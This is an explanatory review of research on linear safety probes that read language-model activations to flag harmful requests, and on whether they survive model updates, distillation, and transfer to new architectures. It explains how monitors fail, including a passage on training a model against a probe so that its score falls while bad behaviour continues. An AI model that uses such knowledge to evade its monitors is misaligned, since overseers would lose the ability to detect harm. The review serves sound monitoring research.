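A simple calculation shows how much damage a rotation should do. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts each follow a bell curve with spread σ, and the two averages are d′ × σ apart. The number d′ measures how well the probe separates the classes. If one takes a random unsafe prompt and a random safe one, the difference between their scores has an average of d′σ and a spread of σ√2. The chance that this difference is positive is the AUROC, so

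AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A separation of 2, for example, gives an AUROC of Φ(1.41), or 0.92.

Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds in the successor's activation space, with the same spread σ in every direction and their centres a distance D apart. The best native probe points from one centre to the other and has a separation of D/σ. The frozen probe points in the old direction, at an angle θ to the new one. Along that direction the centres are only D cos θ apart, but the spread is still σ because the clouds are round. The frozen probe's separation is therefore D cos θ / σ, or cos θ times the native probe's.

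A 30° rotation preserves 87% of a probe's separation, and a 60° rotation preserves 50%. A native probe with an AUROC of 0.95 has a separation of 2.33. Rotating it by 30° reduces the separation to 2.01, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. A 30° rotation may look large on a diagram, but it should lower AUROC by only about 0.03.

On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the native probes' separation, more than the 82% to 86% that this calculation predicts from the angles. The likely reason is that real activations do not vary equally in all directions. Tsatsos divided each number in the activation by its standard deviation, but this does not make the variation equal in all directions, because the numbers are correlated with one another.

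Suppose the centres in the source model differ by 2 in one direction, where the spread is 1. The successor keeps this difference and adds another of 1.15 at right angles to it, which rotates the safety direction by 30°. The frozen probe takes no account of the new difference, so its separation is still 2. The best native probe uses both differences, and its separation is

√(2² + (1.15 / s)²)

where s is the spread in the new direction. If s is 1, the clouds are round, the native probe reaches 2.31, and the frozen probe has 87% of that, as before. If s is 3, the new difference is mostly lost in the noise. The native probe reaches only 2.04, and the frozen probe has 98% of that.

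In both versions of the example, the frozen probe is exactly as accurate as it was on the source model, while the rotation gives the native probe extra information to use. This is close to the pattern in the table, where most frozen probes roughly matched their original AUROC and native probes did better. Still, the evidence for this account is thin. The intervals for three of the four distilled families include the simple cos θ prediction, and for the chat models, the frozen probes kept more than predicted in two families and less in the other two.

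Tsatsos also tested whether distillation had a special effect on the representation of harm, using 38 comparison directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated these directions by about as much as the safety direction, so the test showed no special effect on harm. The angle between two models' safety directions is therefore a poor way to decide whether an old probe still works.

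### Drift and loss of the signal

A frozen probe can fail because of drift, where the model still encodes the property but in a different direction, or loss, where the model no longer encodes it in a form that a linear probe can use. Comparing it with a native probe distinguishes the two. Suppose a probe scores 0.95 on the source model and 0.85 when frozen on the successor. If a native probe scores 0.948, retraining has recovered 98% of the drop, so the problem was drift. If the native probe also scores 0.85, retraining has recovered none of it, and the problem was loss.

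In nearly all the evidence so far, the problem is drift. Duan retrained probes in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. In a separate test, a translation fitted on unlabelled prompts repaired all 111 damaged cells. Shire and Kim compared probes trained before and after an update across 16 sets of layers, and the median AUROC rose by 0.002.

Further training may even strengthen the signal. Native probes performed better on all eight of Tsatsos's successors than on their base models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that detect whether a statement is true. In the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-3, an open model, these probes made fewer errors on models from every later stage of training than on the base model, whatever the number of labelled examples. For harmful requests, a plausible explanation is that chat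 training teaches a model to respond to them differently, which requires it to distinguish them clearly from other requests.

Drift is still dangerous if nobody checks for it. A developer can cause it by training the model to lower a probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can then fall while the bad behaviour continues, so it also tests updating or retraining probes as the model changes.

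A probe can also still detect harmful prompts when the model no longer refuses them. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous paper on compressed models in which a probe's AUROC held up, but this did not guarantee that the model still refused harmful requests.

### Why the studies disagree

In Shire and Kim's study of public updates, no frozen probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.006 across 18 tests on models of up to nine billion parameters. This result widens the disagreement. The three studies differ in almost every part of their design.

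| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Quantised models and small adapters made for the study | Public distilled and chat models | Public releases and stages of training |
| Source models | Chat | Base | Base and chat |
| Prompts | WildGuardMix, XSTest and two others | XSTest and OR-Bench | WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 |
| Tokens | Final token of the formatted prompt | Last eight tokens of raw text | Average over the prompt |
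| Layers | Six fixed layers, all counted | Best layer on the source model | Best layer on the source model |
| Change in AUROC | Median of −0.037 for LoRA | −0.011 to +0.027 | −0.006 to +0.005 |

The choice of task explains part of the gap. Tsatsos tested only probes for harmful requests and used XSTest, the dataset for Duan's most stable probe. The two studies largely agree on these prompts. Duan's worst case was a privacy probe, which accounted for 360 of the 768 large falls, and neither Tsatsos nor Shire and Kim tested one.

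Duan's refusal probe looks more stable than it is, partly because the AUROC scale is compressed near 1. By the formula above, a probe whose AUROC falls by 0.05 loses about 35% of its separation if it started at 0.993, but only 19% if it started at 0.848. Based on Duan's medians, the refusal probe kept roughly 92% of its separation, the harmfulness and high-stakes probes 88%, and the privacy probe 69%. The privacy probe is still the most fragile, but the other three are much closer together than they appear when compared by how often they had large falls in AUROC.

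The dataset cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Duan's harmfulness probe and 11 of Shire and Kim's 18 tests all used WildGuardMix, with very different results. Results on XSTest also conflict. Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's set-up on XSTest and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals. Ordinary probes lost between 4.8 and 9.8 AUROC points, averaged over layers. Duan's refusal probe, tested on one of the same models, had a median loss of 0.5 points over all updates. A few large losses can raise a mean without affecting a median much, and Duan's median also covers updates unrelated to refusal. These differences may explain some of the conflict, but probably not all of it.

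Duan's benchmark made failures more likely by counting layers that no developer would have picked. Shire and Kim found that AUROC fell by at most 0.006 at the chosen layer but by up to 0.106 at others. However, only two of the 156 combinations of layer and test in the first phase of their study met Duan's standard for a large fall or an unusable probe, so layer choice alone cannot explain a failure rate of 43%.

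Combining several layers may help. Bakker and Louizos's probes based on distances to anchors lost at most 4.2 points when they combined six layers, but 4.0 to 13.0 points when they used a single layer. This suggests that much of the benefit came from combining layers rather than from the anchors.

The type of update probably matters as well, and less training may do more harm. DeepSeek's distillation used 800,000 examples and did little harm, while Bakker and Louizos's adapters used at most 512. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B and saved them after 25, 100 and 400 steps. On all three datasets, the average activation of harmless prompts was roughly twice as far from its starting point after 25 steps as after 400. Their largest fall in AUROC, 0.047, also came after 25 steps, or about 400 examples, although that adapter's training data overlapped with the test prompts. The start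 of fine-tuning may disturb activations, and further training may partly undo this. If so, a quick fine-tune by a customer could be riskier for a probe than a major release.

Later stages of training seem to affect probes least. Shire and Kim tested four steps in which developers refined models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and AUROC changed by less than 0.001 each time. Tsatsos found that models trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone had activations almost identical to the base models', with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

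But a difference between small adapters and public releases does not fully explain Duan's results either. Shire and Kim's nine adapters reduced AUROC by a median of only 0.009, about a quarter of Duan's figure for LoRA. The studies also differ in the source model, the penalty on the probe's weights and the tokens the probe uses.

Of these, the choice of tokens is perhaps the most likely cause. The final token of a formatted prompt is usually the same for every prompt, because it belongs to the chat template. The model starts its answer right after this token, so training on new answers may change the token's activation more than those of earlier tokens. An average over many tokens would dilute such a change. When Shire and Kim switched from an average to the final position, the effect of one update on AUROC went from a slight gain to a fall of 0.048. They also chose a new layer and penalty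 for that comparison, and the update had changed the prompt format, so the result is only suggestive. None of these studies varied the tokens while holding everything else fixed. That experiment would take little compute, because a single run of each model gives the activations for every token.

Until someone does it, neither figure is a good forecast for a new case. Duan's 43% mixes strong and weak layers and gives a quarter of its weight to an especially fragile task. Tsatsos's near-zero losses come from one type of task, with layers chosen to work well.

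### Probes that use the model's response

Nearly all of these results are for probes on prompt activations. Many deployed probes also monitor the response, and some evidence suggests that probes on responses are more fragile. In a small check of 12 cells, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on responses and by 0.030 for probes on prompts.

Response probes could plausibly lose more performance after an update than prompt probes. The prompt stays the same, but the model may write a different response, so a response probe may be applied to new text as well as new activations. In some tasks the correct label changes too. A developer can separate the effects of new text and new activations by running the source model's old responses through the successor. If the probe works on the old responses but fails on the new ones, the cause is the change in what the model writes.

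Evidence beyond Duan's 12 cells is scarce. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported that response probes from chat models partly transferred to base models, but according to a later note to the paper, errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported.

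## Carrying a probe to a model with a different architecture

A frozen probe fails on a model trained from scratch, even when the shapes match, because that model does not inherit a coordinate system from a predecessor as fine-tuned and distilled models do. Bakker and Louizos tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. When they moved trivia probes from one model to the other, AUROC averaged 0.48, against about 0.97 for probes used on their original models. Transferred probes for unsafe responses averaged 0.50. Individual trivia results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, so a developer who tried only one task might have wrongly concluded that the probe worked.

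*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) offers an explanation. It found that independently trained transformers, the largest with 70 million parameters, computed the same function in coordinate systems that differed by an essentially random rotation. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for a width of 4,096. With that cosine, the simple cos θ calculation for round clouds predicts that a native AUROC of 0.95 would fall to 0.51.

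But a rotation preserves lengths and angles, so two models can have completely different numbers for every text and still place the same texts close together. Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models become more alike in this respect as they become more capable. However, when EPFL's Brbic Lab corrected for the effects of width and depth, overall similarity between models largely stopped rising with scale, although models still tended to share the same close neighbours. A probe therefore has some common structure to use, but a larger successor may not have more of it.

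### Measuring angles to shared anchors

One way to use the common structure is to discard the coordinates and keep only the angles. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) introduced this method, which describes each activation x by its relation to k fixed anchors:

r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, aₖ)]

Bakker and Louizos measure the angle as

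angle(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|))

where |u| is the length of u. Take again the two imaginary models that encode a malware request as (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) and (0.5, 1.0, 1.5). If the anchor is a question about sourdough, its activations are (0.4, 1.0, 0.8) and (1.0, 0.8, 0.4). The dot product is 1.9 in both models and the angle is 41° in both, so a probe trained on angles gives the same score.

Bakker and Louizos use 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety. They join the activations from every layer into one vector before measuring angles, so nobody has to decide which layer of a 32-layer model corresponds to which layer of a 48-layer one. For Llama-3.1-8B this vector has 131,072 numbers, but the probe receives only 300 or 600 angles.

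If two models differed only by a rotation, their lists of angles would be identical. To test how close real models come to this, Bakker and Louizos hid the anchors' identities and tried to match 600 anchors between two models using only the distances among them. They matched 21% correctly, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. This shows that the models arrange texts in similar ways, but the similarity depends heavily on the pair. For one of the two safety datasets, they matched 47% of the anchors between models of the same family and only 5% between models of different families.

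### How well probes on angles transfer

In the main experiments, Bakker and Louizos trained a probe on one model and applied it unchanged to another. The trivia probes predict which answer to a multiple-choice question is correct. For the safety probes, each model writes a response to every prompt, a separate classifier labels the response safe or unsafe, and the probe predicts that label from the response's activations. The mathematics probes predict from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether it will be correct.

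The usual measure of success in this literature is the share of above-chance AUROC that survives, (transferred − 0.5) / (native − 0.5).

| Task | Native AUROC | Transferred, average source | Transferred, chosen source | Share kept, chosen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: MMLU | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Trivia: TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 | 59% |
| Safety: BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 | 81% |
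| Safety: Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Mathematics: MATH | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 88% |

Averaged within each type of task, the probes kept at least 85%. For that figure, Bakker and Louizos used the source model whose probe did best on the other labelled models, of which there were up to four. A developer with only one predecessor model can't choose a source this way, so the average source is a better guide. With the average source, the safety probes kept 69% on BeaverTails and 84% on Toxic-chat.

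The losses are larger at a fixed false-positive rate. At a rate of 10%, which is far too high for most services, native probes caught 82% of unsafe responses on BeaverTails and 66% on Toxic-chat. Transferred probes caught 64% and 53% with a chosen source, and 55% and 48% with an average one.

More elaborate probes did worse. A small neural network trained on the angles averaged 0.58 and 0.63 after transfer. Rescaling its inputs with statistics from the successor's anchors raised this to 0.77 and 0.78, which suggests the network was sensitive to differences in scale that hardly affected linear probes.

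### From 1 billion to 70 billion parameters

Bakker and Louizos trained probes on three Llama models of different sizes to predict the correct answer to MMLU questions, then applied each probe to all three models.

| Probe trained on | Applied to 1B | Applied to 8B | Applied to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

A probe trained on the smallest model (1B) worked almost as well on the largest model as one trained there, but a probe trained on the largest model performed close to chance on the smallest. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the 1B probe uses features that the larger models also have, while probes from larger models depend on finer distinctions that the 1B model lacks or encodes differently.

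The 1B probe was much better on the 70B model than on the model it came from, which suggests that it may instead detect which answer a model is leaning towards. The 70B model is right more often, so such a probe would score higher on it. Two other results fit this explanation. Across 36 combinations of model and trivia dataset, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the success of probes transferred to it was 0.98. Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on TruthfulQA, chose the right answer 56% of the time, so a probe that tracked its choices perfectly would score about 0.56. Transferred probes averaged 0.46, although a native probe worked well.

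If this is right, we can infer little about safety probes from the table, because whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on how often the model gets trivia right. No comparable test exists for safety probes. Those in the study came from models with three to eight billion parameters, and they performed worst on GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model they were transferred to.

### Failures on newer models

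Bakker and Louizos chose their source probes before they introduced three models from other families. Trivia probes transferred to all three about as well as before, but safety probes did not.

| Successor | BeaverTails, native | BeaverTails, transferred | Toxic-chat, native | Toxic-chat, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.951 | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.856 | 0.630 | 0.869 | 0.726 |
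| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.852 | 0.575 | 0.731 | 0.669 |

The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because only 1% to 5% of these models' responses were unsafe, which leaves two to ten unsafe cases in a test set of 200. Toxic-chat is more informative, with around 20 unsafe cases, but the standard error for Gemma is still 0.11. The safest conclusion is that transfer to a new family can be nearly perfect or quite poor.

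The mathematics result is less ambiguous. Transferred probes scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, and native ones 0.787. The model's activations therefore contain the information in linear form, but not along the directions the transferred probes use. GPT-OSS is the only model in this test with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. Bakker and Louizos name this as a possible cause but cannot separate it from other differences. The text itself may also be a cause, because GPT-OSS reasons at length before it answers, so its first 128 tokens may not resemble the opening of another model's worked solution.

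Transfer also failed between some models of similar age and size. A BeaverTails probe from Mistral-7B scored 0.43 on Llama-3.1-8B, worse than guessing, while the reverse transfer scored 0.83. Neither shared family nor similar size reliably predicted success. Bakker and Louizos also checked whether agreement between two models' anchor distances predicted how well a safety probe would transfer. The rank correlation was 0.15, and its confidence interval included zero. At present, a developer cannot tell from unlabelled data whether a transfer has worked.

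### Rotating the probe

The second method keeps the coordinates and finds the rotation between them. Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) sets out the standard solution, which it uses to line up activations for different languages. For two language models, the steps are as follows:

1. Run the same anchor texts through both models. Put the source's activations in the rows of a matrix A and the successor's in the rows of B.
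2. Subtract the average activation from each, μ_A from the rows of A and μ_B from the rows of B.
3. Find the rotation R (reflections count too) that makes AR as close as possible to B, by the sum of squared differences. The solution comes from factorising AᵀB into U S Vᵀ, where U and V are rotations and S stretches each axis by a different amount. Dropping the stretch gives R = UVᵀ.
4. Rotate the probe. Its new weights are w′ = Rᵀw, and it scores an activation y from the successor as w′ · (y − μ_B) + w · μ_A + b.

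In a two-dimensional example, four anchors are at (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1) in the source model, and at (0, 2), (−1, 0), (0, −2) and (1, 0) in the successor. The factorisation gives a quarter turn, which step 3 keeps, and stretches of 8 and 2, which it discards. The turn changes a probe's weights from (1, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1), and each anchor gets the same score in both models.

If the widths differ, R is rectangular, but the calculation is much the same. The number of anchors is a bigger limitation. After centring, 600 anchors span at most 599 dimensions, while the models Alpman and Altun studied have widths of 2,560 to 4,096. The rotation drops any part of the probe that lies outside those dimensions.

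Alpman and Altun moved probes between all 30 ordered pairs of six models, which came from four families and had between 4 and 12 billion parameters. The anchors were sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset with no connection to the probes' tasks. All labels depended only on the text, and the researchers matched the two classes by length in most datasets so that a probe could not succeed by measuring length. The first 12 pairs gave these results:

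| Task | Native mean-shift | Transferred mean-shift | Share kept | Transferred logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 |
| Unsafe requests (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.911 |
| True statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.802 |
| Hard mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.705 |

Results were similar for the 18 pairs that include Llama or OLMo, where the transferred mean-shift probe kept 87% to 99% of a native mean-shift probe's above-chance AUROC. On TruthfulQA, a native logistic probe is better than a native mean-shift probe, and the transferred probe keeps only 74% of the logistic probe's above-chance AUROC.

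Transferred probes performed worse in harder conditions. Scores for transferred logistic probes dropped from 0.82 to 0.62 when the label was whether the model itself would give in to a user's mistaken opinion. When an attacker could try 20 variations of a prompt injection (text that tries to hijack the model's instructions), a transferred probe caught 50% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, while a native probe caught 83%.

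A developer who replaces models often might translate a probe that has already been translated once. Alpman and Altun tested this by translating probes from one model to a second and then to a third. The median chain kept 96% to 99.9% of what a direct translation achieved, but the worst chain for harmful requests kept only 47%. The median therefore gives little assurance to a developer who has only one chain and no labels to check it with.

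### Why mean-shift probes travel best

Alpman and Altun's results show that logistic regression's large weights on directions with little variation are unlikely to transfer well between models. In all 120 combinations of task and model pair, directions that varied more in the source model tended to match the successor better.

In a small example, the classes differ by 2 in one direction, where the spread is 1, and by 0.2 in another, where the spread is 0.05. A probe that adjusts for spread, as logistic regression roughly does, divides each difference by the square of the spread. This gives it weights of 2 and 80 and an AUROC of 0.999. The mean-shift probe has weights of 2 and 0.2 and an AUROC of only 0.92. Both probes are then applied, with the same weights, to a successor where the classes no longer differ in the second direction and the spread there is 0.5. The first probe's AUROC falls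 to 0.53, while the mean-shift probe's stays at 0.92.

Alpman and Altun tested the whole range between these two types of probe with the formula

w(γ) = [(1 − γ)Σ + γvI]⁻¹ Δ

where Δ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is the covariance matrix (the variances and correlations within each class), v is the average variance and I is the identity matrix. At γ = 0 the probe adjusts fully for spread, and at γ = 1 it is the mean-shift probe. On TruthfulQA, γ = 0.1 gave an AUROC of 0.904 on the native model and 0.645 after transfer, whereas γ = 1 gave 0.873 and 0.824. The native score peaked at γ = 0.9, where the transferred score was 0.813, so tuning γ on the source model would have cost little. Tuning a logistic probe's penalty on the source model did more harm. Alpman and Altun found that it left the penalty too weak, and the resulting probes trailed mean-shift probes after transfer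 by 0.02 to 0.07 on three of the four tasks.

More training data can make transfer worse. With γ fixed at 0.1, increasing the TruthfulQA training set from 30 examples to 300 raised native AUROC from 0.826 to 0.889 but lowered transferred AUROC from 0.719 to 0.625. The larger sample let the probe learn details specific to the source model. This was an exploratory check on one task, but it is evidence against using a probe's score on the old model to predict its score on the new one.

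The explanation is incomplete. Alpman and Altun predicted that the mean-shift probe's lead would shrink as the training set grew, but it did not shrink on any of the four tasks. There was also an exception to the rule when they trained probes on one prompt-injection dataset and tested them on another, where logistic probes transferred better, at 0.835 against 0.781.

### Why a closer fit transfers worse

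Real models surely differ by more than a rotation, so more flexible maps should do better, and on the anchors they do. The next table shows results with 20,000 anchors. "Fit" is the share of variation in held-out anchor activations that the map reproduces, and AUROC is for mean-shift probes over the four tasks.

| Map | Fit | AUROC after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation with one overall scale factor | 0.41 | 0.891 |
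| Rotation plus a neural network | 0.58 | 0.868 |
| Neural network | 0.64 | 0.849 |
| Ridge regression | 0.66 | 0.870 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.66 | 0.875 |

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, multiplies the signal in each direction by σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ² measures how much the anchors vary in that direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. The signal stays almost unchanged in directions where the anchors vary a lot and shrinks towards zero in the rest. In Alpman and Altun's data, ridge regression kept 88% of the signal in the strongest quarter of directions and 12% in the weakest quarter.

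This is sensible for reproducing SQuAD sentences, since the strongest quarter of the directions holds 97% of their variation. But a probe for something else may need the weaker three quarters, which hold 20% of the native probe's squared weight for TruthfulQA and 40% for MATH-500. A rotation cannot shrink any direction within the space the anchors span, so it preserves the probe's balance between strong and weak directions.

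A direction may hardly vary across encyclopaedia sentences and still differ greatly between harmful and harmless requests. A mean-shift probe correctly gives such a direction a large weight, but a ridge map fitted on encyclopaedia sentences then removes it. This is consistent with the finding that probes should avoid directions with little variation, because this direction does vary across the requests.

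*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained separately on different languages. A general linear map had a lower error than a rotation (0.44 against 0.69), but the rotation was better at finding the matching sentence in the other language. However, Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues extended the Procrustes method to three or more models at once in *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* and concluded that a strictly distance-preserving map, such as a rotation, is suboptimal.

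A map that works for reading activations may not work for changing them. Alpman and Altun's preliminary attempts to write rotated activations back into a model failed by their own criteria. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, however, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues trained a separate map for each pair of models and successfully transferred steering vectors. These are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, such as making it refuse harmful requests.

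The choice of anchors mattered more than their number. On the transfer between prompt-injection datasets, 600 anchors drawn equally from prose, code, dialogue and non-English text raised the mean-shift AUROC from 0.781 to 0.887, while 5,000 SQuAD sentences raised it only to 0.849. Unlabelled texts from the probe's own domain raised it most, to 0.914. Saved user traffic could supply such texts where privacy rules allow it.

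### Where the two papers disagree

Both papers conclude that linear probes can move between independently trained models without new labels, but they recommend different ways of doing it.

| | Bakker and Louizos | Alpman and Altun |
|---|---|---|
| Common language | Angles to anchors | A fitted rotation |
| Layers | All | One, 60% of the way up |
| Anchors | From the probe's own training data | Unrelated sentences |
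| Probe | Logistic regression | Mean-shift |
| Several source models | Choose the best | Average their probes |
| Existing probe | Must be retrained on angles | Can be translated as it is |

Alpman and Altun compared the two methods on their own tasks. Rotated logistic probes had a median AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.712 for logistic probes on angles. The gap was wider for mean-shift probes, at 0.878 and 0.706. They attributed part of the gap to how Bakker and Louizos join the layers. Activation vectors are much longer in some layers than in others, so those layers dominate the angle. Scaling the activation vectors to the same length in every layer raised the AUROC of the logistic probes on angles from 0.712 to 0.735.

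The comparison probably understates how well the angle method works. Alpman and Altun gave both methods SQuAD anchors, whereas Bakker and Louizos take anchors from the same dataset as the training prompts. A harmful request may be about equally far from every encyclopaedia sentence in SQuAD, and its angles would then carry little information. Bakker and Louizos did not test rotations, so nobody has yet compared the methods with in-domain anchors for both.

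Alpman and Altun's own data also support one argument for using every layer. The AUROC of their transferred mean-shift probes on TruthfulQA dropped from 0.824 at 60% of the models' depth to 0.667 at 50%. They had fixed the 60% depth in advance to avoid tuning it on the successors, but a developer with a new task and no labels would not know which depth to use. The choice hardly mattered for harmful requests, because the AUROC was 0.978 at one depth and 0.972 at the other.

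The rotation is the more practical method for a developer who already has an ordinary probe and wants to move it. It also takes less compute to run, because the rotated probe is still a single dot product at one layer, while the angle method requires collecting activations from every layer and comparing them with hundreds of stored anchors.

### What a translated probe is worth

Alpman and Altun calculated that, to train a native probe that matches the transferred one, a developer would need at most 4 labelled examples from the successor for XSTest, 19 for hh-rlhf, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for MATH-500. A second analysis gave 6, 28, 13 and 53, so the numbers are approximate. Averaging the probes from several source families raised the number of examples needed to match them to more than 64 for hh-rlhf and MATH-500, but only to 6 for XSTest and 27 for TruthfulQA.

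One person could label that many prompts in an afternoon, and a developer who still has the old labelled texts does not need to label any. Translating the probe is therefore mainly useful when those texts are unavailable, and perhaps in the first hours after a release, before anyone has trained a native probe. It adds little once even a few labels are available. A probe that combined the transferred direction with up to 16 labelled examples clearly beat both the transferred probe and a native one on only one of the four tasks.

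A developer could instead use a classifier that reads the text itself, which needs no translation because it doesn't depend on the model being monitored. Alpman and Altun tested two small text classifiers, which did as well as transferred probes when the test prompts resembled the training data but worse on most unfamiliar prompts. On a set of harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both scored 0.76, against 0.95 for the transferred probe. A developer who expects to lose access to the training texts could train a stronger text classifier beforehand as a fallback.

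A translated probe also comes with no evidence that it works on the new model. Testing it would require enough labelled harmful prompts to meet Van Calster and colleagues' minimum of 100 to 200 cases, which is more than enough to train a native probe that would probably match or beat it.

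## How model size affects a probe trained afresh

A developer who still has the labelled texts can skip translation and train a new probe on the larger model. The old test results do not describe the new probe, but they may help predict how good it will be. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Yuchen Wu of the University of Washington and Jerry Wei of Anthropic tested this idea on 20 base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. New probes made fewer errors on larger models, and the improvement was regular enough that results from small models could be used to make a rough forecast for the next size up.

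### Why the study needed new data

Wu and Wei first tried 26 public safety datasets. On 14 of them they could also test a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words and word pairs in a text. It reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00, so the wording alone predicted many of the labels. A probe can score well on such data with little contribution from the language model. With only 32 labelled examples, probes on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.90 or more on seven of the 14 datasets. None of the 14 was large enough to train a probe on 100,000 examples.

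*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports AUROC near this ceiling in very small models. Probes trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts averaged an AUROC of 0.982 across 12 models with 0.5 billion to 1.3 billion parameters, so a larger model could have raised the average by at most 0.018. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate averaged 80% and differed by up to 34 percentage points between models, which left plenty of room for improvement that was barely visible in AUROC.

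Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets with up to a million training examples each. The examples come in minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the words that determine the label.

- **Truth:** a statement such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", paired with the same statement about the Marine Corps, which is false.
- **Sycophancy:** a user makes a true or a false claim, and the assistant agrees in the same words both times.
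- **Policy violation:** the same content appears with a rule that it breaks or with one that it does not.
- **General harm:** a request about printing "twenty pound notes" at home, paired with one about printing "stage money notes".
- **Jailbreak:** largely the same requests inside one of 261 disguises, such as role-play instructions or a simple cipher.
- **Prompt injection:** the same kind of request hidden in an email, web page or other document that an AI agent reads.

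All six labels depend only on the text. Even in the sycophancy data, Wu and Wei wrote the assistant's replies in advance, so the probe never has to detect a model's own decision to flatter someone.

Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one token at one layer. The streaming probe, which follows the design in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reads every layer, scores every token and takes the highest smoothed score. They trained each kind at ten training set sizes, from 32 to a million labels, and tested it on 36,000 further examples.

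### The two laws

Wu and Wei measure error as E = 1 − AUROC, so guessing has an error of 0.5 and a perfect probe has an error of 0. For streaming probes on the truth data with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. The seven sizes lie close to the curve

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Each doubling in size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. Halving the error takes a model about 23 times as large.

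E(N) is a floor, the error that remains when labels are plentiful. With D labels, the predicted error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

where B = 3,400. The last fraction is the share of the distance from guessing to the floor that the probe has yet to cover. It is 1 with no labels and shrinks towards 0 as labels accumulate. It equals one half when D = B/√N, which is 3,400 labels for a model with one billion parameters and 1,700 for one with four billion. A model four times as large therefore needs half as many labels to get halfway.

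For a probe trained with 10,000 labels on a 14-billion-parameter model, the error floor is 0.15 × 14^(−0.22) = 0.084, and the remaining fraction is 3,400 / (3,400 + 10,000 × √14) = 0.083. The predicted error is therefore 0.084 + 0.416 × 0.083 = 0.12, an AUROC of 0.88. This agrees with the measurements, in which the error fell to 0.15 at about 3,700 labels and to 0.10 at about 17,000.

For a 72-billion-parameter model with only 1,000 labels, the floor is lower, at 0.059, but the remaining fraction is 3,400 / (3,400 + 8,490) = 0.286. The predicted error is 0.059 + 0.441 × 0.286 = 0.185, more than three times the floor. The formula therefore predicts a worse probe for the larger model with few labels than for the smaller model with many. The real probe did better than predicted, reaching an error of 0.15 with about 790 labels.

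The formula's constants came from seven models, including these two, so the examples test how well the curve fits, not whether it can forecast. The fit is much worse for the 32-billion-parameter model. With 4,700 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.12, but the measured error was 0.20. The 14-billion-parameter model needed only 3,700 labels to reach 0.15. A developer who moved from the 14-billion to the 32-billion model and retrained a streaming probe on the same 4,000 labels would have got a worse probe, even though the larger model has the lower floor.

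The last-token probe would have been a safer choice. The number of labels it needs to get halfway to its floor fell with each increase in model size, from about 1,800 on the smallest model to 15 on the largest. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it was also more accurate than the streaming probe when the developer had fewer than about 9,100 labels. With a million labels, the streaming probe was ahead by 0.08 AUROC on the smallest model but by less than 0.005 on the two largest. The best design for the old model may not be the best for its successor, and the streaming probe's extra complexity seems to matter least on large models with plenty of labels.

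### Forecasting the next model

To test the laws as forecasts, Wu and Wei fitted them to at least three of the smallest models in a family and predicted the error for the next size up. They made 72 predictions, all at the largest number of labels, across six tasks, three families and both kinds of probe. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Extrapolating a straight line through the two largest models already measured came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

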